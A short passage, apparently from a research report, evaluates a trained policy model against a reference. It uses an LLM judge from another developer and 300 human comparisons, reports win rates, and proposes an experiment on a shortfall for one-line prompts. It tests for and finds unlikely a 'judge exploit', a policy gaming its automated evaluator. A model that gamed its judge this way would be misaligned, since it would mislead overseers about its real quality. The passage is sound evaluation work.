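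With a judge from another developer, the policy has a 68% win rate over the reference and a shortfall of 13 points on the one-line prompts. People who judged 300 of the comparisons with the reference preferred the policy 67% of the time, with a margin of error of 5.3 points. A large judge exploit is therefore unlikely, and the opponent-specific gain does not depend on using one particular judge.

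Against the stronger model, the policy gained 13 of the 18 points that the odds rule predicted, so about 70% of the expected improvement transferred. To test directly whether the one-line answers caused the shortfall, the developers could train a new policy against the expanded answers while keeping the original SFT model as the anchor. If they did cause it, the new policy should do better against the stronger model on those prompts, even if it beats the original reference less often.
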